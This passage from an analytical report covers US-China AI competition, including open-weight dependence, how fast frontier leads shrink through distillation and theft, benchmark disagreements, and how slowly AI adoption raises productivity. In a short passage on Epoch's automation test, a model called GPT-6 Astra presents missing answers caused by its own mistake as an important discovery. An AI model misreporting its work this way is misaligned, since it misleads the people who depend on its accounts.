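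American companies have made similar choices. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend that also named DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article in The Record, the chairs consider the companies' use of Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

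Switching models is much easier at some times than at others, so the chairs' warning is compatible with the Ugandan case. Suppose a company would save $1,000 a month with a different model but would have to spend $20,000 adapting and testing it. It would need 20 months to recover that money, and by then it would probably want a newer model anyway. When it upgrades, it has to do much of that testing even if it stays with the same supplier, so changing suppliers at that point costs little extra. A company with one chatbot might switch at its next upgrade, but one that has built Chinese models into hundreds of internal tools could well need years.

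The supplier's power over its users also depends on what they get from it:

| What the user gets from abroad | What the supplier can do later | What the user must do to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded open weights | Stop publishing new versions | Adapt and test another model, usually with the same data |
| Access to a closed model | Raise the price, change the model or cut off access | Adjust the software and test another model |
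| Cloud services | Raise the price, cut off access or hand over data under its home country's laws | Move data and software, and retrain staff |
| Chips | Withhold new chips, repairs and software updates | Buy new hardware and rewrite software for it |

China is doing best with open weights, which give a supplier the least power over its users. If Alibaba stopped publishing models tomorrow, the Ugandan developers would still have their copy of Qwen. A hidden flaw in the weights would be a more serious danger, because it could harm users even while they still had the model. America's strength is in chips and cloud services, where switching suppliers is expensive. Fortune points out that foreign customers of both are exposed to American export controls and data laws. A country that buys the full American stack in the name of sovereignty may therefore depend on Washington more than one that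 runs a Chinese model on its own servers, although those servers probably contain American chips too.

Chinese companies hope that free models will lead customers to buy products that are harder to switch away from. Brookings describes a strategy of giving away the model to attract developers and then charging for support and integration. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services in emerging markets, and Chinese planners want to explore building computing infrastructure abroad. Some Chinese developers now adapt their models to Chinese chips. Zhipu, for example, optimised its GLM models for Huawei's processors, partly to qualify for public contracts in China. Foreign developers who get used to such models may eventually want the chips that run them best.

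China currently can't make enough advanced chips for its own needs, so it has few to sell abroad. A developer in Kampala who wants to run Qwen at scale will probably rent Nvidia chips, and both governments could count that as a success.

Technical standards could outlast any of these products. If a health ministry writes its purchasing rules around one country's systems, later suppliers have to meet those rules, even if the original model is no longer in use. Both governments understand this. Washington includes standards in its export package, and Beijing wants partner countries to develop them jointly through its new organisations.

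## How long a lead at the frontier lasts

Being first to the frontier is worth more if the second country takes a long time to reach it. According to Epoch AI, every model that led its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

America therefore stayed ahead for about three years, but it was usually the only country with a given level of capability for well under a year. Staying ahead may be enough for a company that wants to sell the best model, but not for a government that hopes for a decisive strategic advantage.

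In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) doubts that dropping safety rules and sprinting for a while can give a country a lead that rivals can't quickly close. People who think it can work expect the cost of data centres, export controls on chips and the expense of switching models to protect the leader.

Abiri replies that the gap shrank despite all this. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China and, in 2024, nearly 12 times as much private AI investment.

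The compute figure is Heim's, and the Arena and investment figures come from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The next edition reported an American lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026), so the gap had stopped closing on this measure. Abiri is more convincing on why rivals catch up at all.

### How followers catch up

A follower can often copy an advance without knowing exactly how the leader made it, because seeing that something works saves the follower from using compute on things that don't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1.

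Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI adds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Since American companies can copy Chinese methods too, shared knowledge doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

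Staff moves have the same limitation. Researchers who change jobs take unpublished practical knowledge with them, and Abiri points out that trade-secret law doesn't stop them from using their general skills. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Yet migration may help the leader on balance. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

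A rival can catch up much faster through theft. Stealing a training method saves it some experiments, while stealing a model's weights gives it the finished product. The rival still needs chips to run the model, and it can't learn how to build the next one from the weights alone. Abiri cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details of its internal AI work. Public evidence can't show how much such thefts have helped rivals catch up, since successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

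Laboratories that release open weights are legally giving away the finished product. Open weights do less to help China catch up with America than one might expect, because the strongest American models are closed and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) notes that most Chinese laboratories publish theirs. But they help everyone else stay close to both countries. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

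### Falling costs

Followers also benefit from waiting, because AI gets cheaper. Abiri cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running models, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

These are the costs of running a model, so they are better evidence of how soon many people can afford a capability than of how soon a rival can create it. Small models have also improved greatly. Willison (2026) noted in August that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored within one point of GLM-5.2, a two-month-old Chinese model with 753 billion parameters, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

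Training costs have fallen more slowly in Abiri's example. Matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 by 2022. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the same model after two years. Chinese companies have usually needed much less time, partly because their budgets are growing and they learn from the leaders.

### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed way of learning from a leader. A company sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the research and training that made those answers good.

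Distillation doesn't need enormous amounts of text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller student models lose more of the teacher's ability. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

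Student models can also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but badly on other tasks. A model probably also needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason reliably across many kinds of task, and the follower has to pay for that training.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) thinks distillation explains at least some of China's progress, but concedes that its exact extent and effect are unknown.

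Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective, but less than ten times. If the gain is threefold, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to about threefold. Distillation could then be the largest single reason for the catch-up, with Chinese engineering still accounting for a good deal of it.

The analyst scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, as one would expect if large-scale distillation had begun then. But the analyst gives this little weight, because following is easier than leading and the comparison selected the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

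How long the American lead lasts depends partly on how much of China's progress relies on American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other American sources. A follower that mainly distils would slow down if the leader did, but one with its own research could use the slowdown to overtake.

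### What the measurements show

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likened that model, released in June, to an American one from the previous December, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, the lag was four months.

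On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). A week after the launch, British and American government testers found K3 far behind leading American models at cyberattacks, with a score of 32.2 percent against their average of 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

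In October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind. Artificial Analysis seems to have changed its scale during the year, so these gaps may not be comparable.

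| Source | Chinese models | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Business Today, from the Stanford AI Index | Best model, March 2026 | 2.7 percent of Arena score |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
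| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

Stanford's percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If the best model scores about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer that model in roughly 56 percent of comparisons. Those comparisons would often involve everyday requests that both models handle well.

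Many benchmarks have also become too easy. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. An average that includes several nearly perfect mathematics scores will hide much of that difference.

CAISI therefore estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

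probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In CAISI's overall scoring, a model gains little credit for a task that almost every model solves. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

The choice of tests matters even with a good formula. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro about two months behind, rather than eight. CAISI might have its own reasons to find an American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check it, but developers also can't easily train their models on it.

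According to scaling01, agent tasks and fairly short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. A business choosing a model may care most about the six-week gap, while a government worried about cyberattacks should pay more attention to the tests K3 failed.

Even a single index can give different estimates of how long a lead is. Epoch AI puts the best open models four months behind the best closed ones and 8 points behind on its index. The frontier gains an average of 14 points a year, so 8 points would take nearly seven months. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so an estimated lag of a few months can easily double or halve depending on how one interpolates between releases.

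### What could make leads last longer

All these comparisons can leave out models that companies have not released to the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it in April through a restricted programme. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57. Including the restricted model nearly doubled the American lead, from 20 points to 36.

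Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from distilling it. Its developer can still use it for research, or to train a smaller model for sale. But the company gives up sales of its best product, and it may need that revenue to buy the next generation of chips. Selling more access gives rivals more chances to copy the model's answers.

Most estimates of a lead measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index by this measure. The analyst scaling01 also estimates when the follower will reach the leader's present ability, and expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview nine to 11 months after its launch.

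The two methods would give much more different results if using AI for AI research sped up only the leader. Suppose China starts 8 index points behind and both countries improve by 14 points a year. China is then about seven months behind by either method. If the American rate doubles and China's doesn't, the gap after a year is 22 points. The best Chinese model then matches the best American model of about nine months earlier, but at its own pace China would need 19 months to reach the current American level.

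Compute could also widen the gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may already be widening. Epoch AI thinks China's shortage of chips makes it unlikely that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer run, when China may produce enough good chips of its own.

### Signs to look for

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 160 on Epoch's index. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model will reach that score by March 2027. China's average lag is seven months, so a Chinese model would reach it by early January if that average held. If none has by the spring, American leads are probably starting to last longer.

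The recent crackdown on distillation and offshore chips should help show how much Chinese AI companies depend on American models and chips. EconoTimes reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which was expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Long delays would suggest that the companies depended heavily on one or both. If they keep their usual pace without either, a leader can't expect tighter restrictions to protect its position for long.

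A high score by a Chinese model on a hard private test would be better evidence that China is catching up than another near-perfect mathematics result. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro, so there was no sign of progress on that test between April and June.

The gap between the models American companies release and the ones they use internally may matter most. If it grows, Chinese models could stay five or six months behind on public benchmarks while falling further behind the models that do AI research. Only evaluators with access to the companies' unreleased models could detect this.

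## Whether advanced AI would spread faster than past technologies

A lead of about seven months is worth little if an economy takes decades to adopt new AI models, because the follower will have equally good models long before the leader has made much use of its own. If firms could adopt them within a year or two, the same lead could be worth a great deal.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this disagreement the "diffusion crux". It concerns how quickly AGI would transform the economy once built, not when AGI will arrive. Some people who expect AGI soon still don't expect the economy to change much before the 2040s.

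A survey of AI researchers offers little evidence of a long delay between AI's capability and its adoption. The median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that full automation of labour would take until 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. However, the questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The gap is therefore mainly evidence that people answer differently when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

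### Why electricity was slow

Ding puts the lag for electricity at about four decades, while others put it at five, mostly because they start counting from different dates. The economic historian Paul David dated the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the 1920s, about four decades after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882 and about five after the generator of 1871.

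According to David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. A factory owner whose steam engine still worked had little reason to scrap it, especially while electricity was expensive. Replacing the engine with a motor saved some energy, but the larger savings came from redesigning the whole factory, which few engineers and architects yet knew how to do.

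The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a week. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign how everyone works, and output falls to 90 units a week. Everyone is working as well as before, but measured productivity drops by 10 percent because statisticians mostly don't count a better way of working as output. When the ten return and the firm makes 120 units a week, measured productivity is 20 percent above where it started. This overstates the improvement, because the redesign now contributes to production but isn't counted as one of the firm's inputs. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

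People can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result. A firm that has spent a year on a useless chatbot also has lower productivity, and its managers can also say that the gains are coming. To tell whether a firm's low productivity is the early part of a J-curve, researchers have to check whether the firm is reorganising its work.

### A colleague that installs itself

People who expect AI to spread quickly think it could redesign the workplaces that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. They imagine a system that works like a remote colleague, with its own email account and access to the firm's files. It would read past work, learn the job by doing it and ask when something was unclear. If it found that three people spent their days copying figures between two old programs, it would write software to connect them.

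Such a system would address the shortage of skilled people that Ding thinks holds technologies back, because a firm that had trained one copy could run a hundred more. Sarma and colleagues add that competition would push firms to adopt it, and cite a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which automating some mental work speeds up the automation of the rest.

People have been quick to try AI. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) put the use of generative AI at 53 percent of the population within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. But signing up for a chatbot does not by itself change how a firm works.

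An AI colleague would be much easier to bring into a firm than electricity was, because it could use the same inbox and spreadsheets as everyone else. But a firm that changed nothing else would be like the early electric factories that kept their old shafts and belts. To gain more, it would have to let the AI change who does what. The AI might draft a good plan for this in an afternoon, but managers whose departments would be abolished would still have a say in whether the firm adopted it.

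### What capability does not remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. They think developing methods, building products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limits, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't by itself speed up the other two.

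In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are now closer to the people they disagree with on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects appear.

Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues give. AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check that drugs are safe. They therefore ask how trials could be faster, for instance by simulating some tests on computers. If governments can shorten such delays, how fast AI spreads depends partly on policy, and two countries with the same model could get very different results from it.

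Distrust and unclear liability can slow the adoption of an AI system even if it works well. Kapoor and colleagues mention that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. A hospital also needs to know who pays if an AI system makes a mistake, and courts have to decide that however intelligent the system is. In factories and on building sites, somebody has to make and install robots before AI can do much of the physical work.

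A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why the slow parts matter so much:

overall speed-up = 1 / (share of work AI can't speed up + share it can ÷ speed-up of that share)

Dubach (2026) applies it to software, where writing code is only 25 to 35 percent of the work. If the share is 30 percent and AI doubles the speed of coding, the whole job goes 1.18 times as fast. If coding were instant, the job would go 1.43 times as fast.

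An AI colleague should be able to help with the other 70 percent too, such as testing the program and finding out what the customer wants. If AI did 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job would go 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining tenth, still done by people, would take up more than half of the time. Both camps can therefore be right about the same firm, because AI would transform it but people would still limit how fast it could work.

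### Experiments with programmers

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and few regulators restrict how they use it. If AI raised productivity quickly anywhere, it should have done so in software.

METR's first experiment, in early 2025, surprised many people. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

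METR (2026) began a larger experiment that August, with 57 developers, newer tools and more than 800 tasks. The results were better for AI, though still uncertain:

| Developers | Time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Ten of the original group, late 2025 | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
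| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the later data and found an overall speed-up of 6 percent. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

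These figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to that. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

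The developers' reluctance is good evidence that they had come to depend on AI within a year. It is weaker evidence that AI made them more productive, since the original group had also liked the tools even though using them slowed their work.

Asking people directly produces much larger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

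Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Pay, hours and national productivity

The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of what people earn. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including marketing, IT support and teaching. They compared changes in earnings and recorded hours between workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that didn't. They found no effect on either two years after ChatGPT's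 launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

In the first version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that chatbots saved users an average of 3 percent of their time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Workers may have used that hour to do better work or to go home less tired, neither of which would appear in pay records. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the labour market than about productivity. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much.

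The Danish researchers did find signs of reorganisation. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some organised way, and workers had new tasks such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, workers who adopted chatbots also tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful, but too few had done so to affect average earnings. The early part of a J-curve should look like this, but the later rise isn't guaranteed, because firms can reorganise around a technology that turns out to be worth little.

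National figures are harder to interpret. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9 percent over the three months, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It grew 2.1 percent over the whole year, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so growth in the other three quarters averaged about 1.6 percent at an annual rate. The yearly figure is close to the American average since 1947.

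No one can yet say how much of the recent productivity growth is due to AI. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and America has been building data centres rapidly. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

A modest effect on national productivity would be almost impossible to see. If a third of American workers used AI and each spent a 3 percent time saving entirely on producing more, productivity would rise by about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, much less than the normal variation between quarters. Large effects are easier to rule out. Many of METR's respondents believe they have doubled the value of their output since getting AI. If even a tenth of workers had done that over the past year, national productivity would have risen by roughly 10 percent.

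### Can AI do the whole job yet?

Most of these studies measured how people use AI as a tool. The argument for rapid diffusion is about AI that can do the work itself, so it depends more on whether models can complete whole assignments.

AI agents are quickly getting better at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, from architectural drawings to video editing. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The best AI agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8 percent, although it also had better supporting software.

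Epoch AI tried something similar on its own work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

In October, the best models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as a failure because somebody would have had to find and fix mistakes in every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models. An employee who did that would have taken up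 more of their colleagues' time than the experiment saved.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A country or company can therefore lead on benchmarks without having the most useful model for work.

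These scores exclude a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The researchers expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the required quality. If they are right, a firm may get little from AI on a task for years and then hand it over within weeks, so slow productivity growth so far would be a poor guide to the next few years.

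However, Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, so it is unusually willing to use it, and no regulator has to approve its charts. Its test can show when AI is good enough to do the work, but not how long a bank or hospital would then take to use it. Most jobs also involve dealing with people or physical things. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest Claude is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

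The models' remaining weaknesses matter particularly for the idea of a colleague that installs itself, because reorganising a firm is an open-ended task. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and those with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved very fast. Epoch's models likewise did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. An AI system could be an excellent programmer and still be bad at deciding which work each department should give up.

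This gap may close soon. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), people from both camps still agreed that AI might keep failing at routine tasks until 2029 while having an economic impact comparable to the internet's. A year later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought AI might well beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If that happens, the remaining dispute will be mostly about permission, trust and equipment.

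### What faster diffusion would do to a lead

A simple model can show how much the speed matters. Suppose AI eventually raises productivity by 50 percent in two countries, and the gains arrive at a steady rate. Country A gets the technology seven months before country B. A's advantage grows until B gets the technology too, then stays the same until A has finished adopting it. At its largest, it is:

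largest advantage = 50 points × (7 months ÷ months needed for full adoption)

Suppose instead that A and B get the technology on the same day, but A needs a fifth less time to adopt it fully. A's lead is largest when it finishes. At that point B has four-fifths of the gains, so A is 10 points ahead however long adoption takes.

| Time B needs for full adoption | A's largest advantage from a seven-month lead | A's largest advantage from adopting in a fifth less time |
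|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.7 points | 10 points |
| 10 years | 2.9 points | 10 points |
| 2 years | 14.6 points | 10 points |

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, being good at adoption matters far more than getting the technology first. If it takes only two years to spread, the lead matters more. The crossover in this example is just under three years, so AI would have to spread very fast by historical standards for a seven-month lead to matter more than adoption. B eventually catches up in both cases, and quite soon in the two-year case.

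B might not catch up if A could use its early gains to pull further ahead, for example by spending them on more chips and research. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes both possibilities. The spread of technology between countries and the difficulty of putting new capital to use can shrink an early lead, but strong enough feedback can turn a modest lead into extreme economic dominance. The paper finds that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is still small. National productivity figures would give a follower's government poor warning, because they would show no gain while the leader was in the dip of its J-curve.

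## Which country uses AI more

A country's skill at adopting AI may matter more than a seven-month lead. In the best-known comparison of this skill, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China was almost as good as the United States at producing innovations but much worse at spreading them.

### How Ding measured the diffusion deficit

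Ding used the Global Innovation Index, in which a United Nations agency ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted indicators into those that reflect a country's ability to innovate and those that reflect its ability to spread innovations, then averaged the country's ranks in each group. A lower average is better.

| | Average rank for innovation | Average rank for diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
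| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 places |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 places |

By this method the United States also has a diffusion deficit, though less than half as large as China's. One reason may be that some of the innovation indicators favour big countries. They include the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. A country of 1.4 billion people can do well on both even if most of its universities and firms are mediocre. The diffusion indicators include the strength of links between businesses and universities, which three outstanding institutions can't provide for a whole country.

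Averages of ranks are also sensitive to one bad result. A country that ranks 20th on four indicators and 110th on a fifth has an average rank of 38.

The ranks describe technology in general and come from the 2020 edition of the index, which predates ChatGPT. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), Ding still cited a 2017 ranking that placed China 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States.

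Ding also compared how many universities in each country could train AI engineers. He counted those with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This seems a poor measure of the broad training he has in mind. It would probably exclude the vocational school in Guangdong that trained Yuan Wenkai, his own example of the kind of engineer a country needs.

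Since 2020, China has become stronger at innovation. About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners*. If diffusion has not improved as much, the gap between China's innovation and its diffusion has grown.

### The Soviet precedent

After the Second World War, many observers overestimated the Soviet Union's technological strength because they focused on what Soviet scientists could invent and paid too little attention to how slowly inventions reached ordinary factories. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of China's rise have the same bias.

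For example, Soviet engineers were pioneers of continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, but Soviet steelworks adopted it far more slowly than Japanese ones did.

The causes of the Soviet problem don't carry over to China very well. A Soviet plant manager had an output target, and stopping a production line to install new equipment put that target at risk. A Chinese manufacturer with dozens of competitors has more to fear from keeping its old equipment than from replacing it. But fierce competition also leaves firms with less money for reorganisation. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that total profits in China's electric-vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. The Soviet case shows that a diffusion deficit can last for decades in an innovative country, but it doesn't show whether China's will.

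### Newer comparisons

CSIS collected more recent figures, but they conflict on which country is ahead. Two come from surveys, one by the software company SAS with the research firm Coleman Parkes and the other by the consultancy McKinsey. CSIS also used estimates from Microsoft, which has since published a later edition, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

| Source and date | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | China | United States |
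|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations | "Using" generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations | "Fully implementing" it | Slightly behind | Slightly ahead |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents in Greater China and North America | Using AI | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | Used a generative AI product during the period | 16.3% | 28.3% |
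| CSIS, 2024 | Factory robots | In operation | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

China leads by 18 points in the first row and trails by 12 in the fourth. Both figures could be accurate, since a country's companies can adopt AI faster than its people do. But the differences in wording alone could produce much of the disagreement.

### Consumers

China ranks 61st in the world for AI use by Microsoft's figures, level with the global average. The American lead over China grew from 10.9 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.0 in the second.

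China still has far more users because it has far more people. CSIS applied Microsoft's percentages for the first half of 2025 to each country's working-age population and got 150.4 million Chinese users and 57.9 million American ones. Those totals matter to a company that wants customers or data, but the percentage of people who use AI is more relevant to productivity.

Microsoft's percentage for China is one of its weaker estimates. Campus Technology reports that Microsoft starts with data from over a billion Windows devices and then adjusts for the devices it can't see. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data cover parts of China poorly. Microsoft's method also gives DeepSeek 89 percent of the Chinese market, which is hard to believe because ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more monthly users in China than DeepSeek did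 by the second half of 2025. Many people use Doubao on their phones, so Microsoft may be missing a good part of Chinese use.

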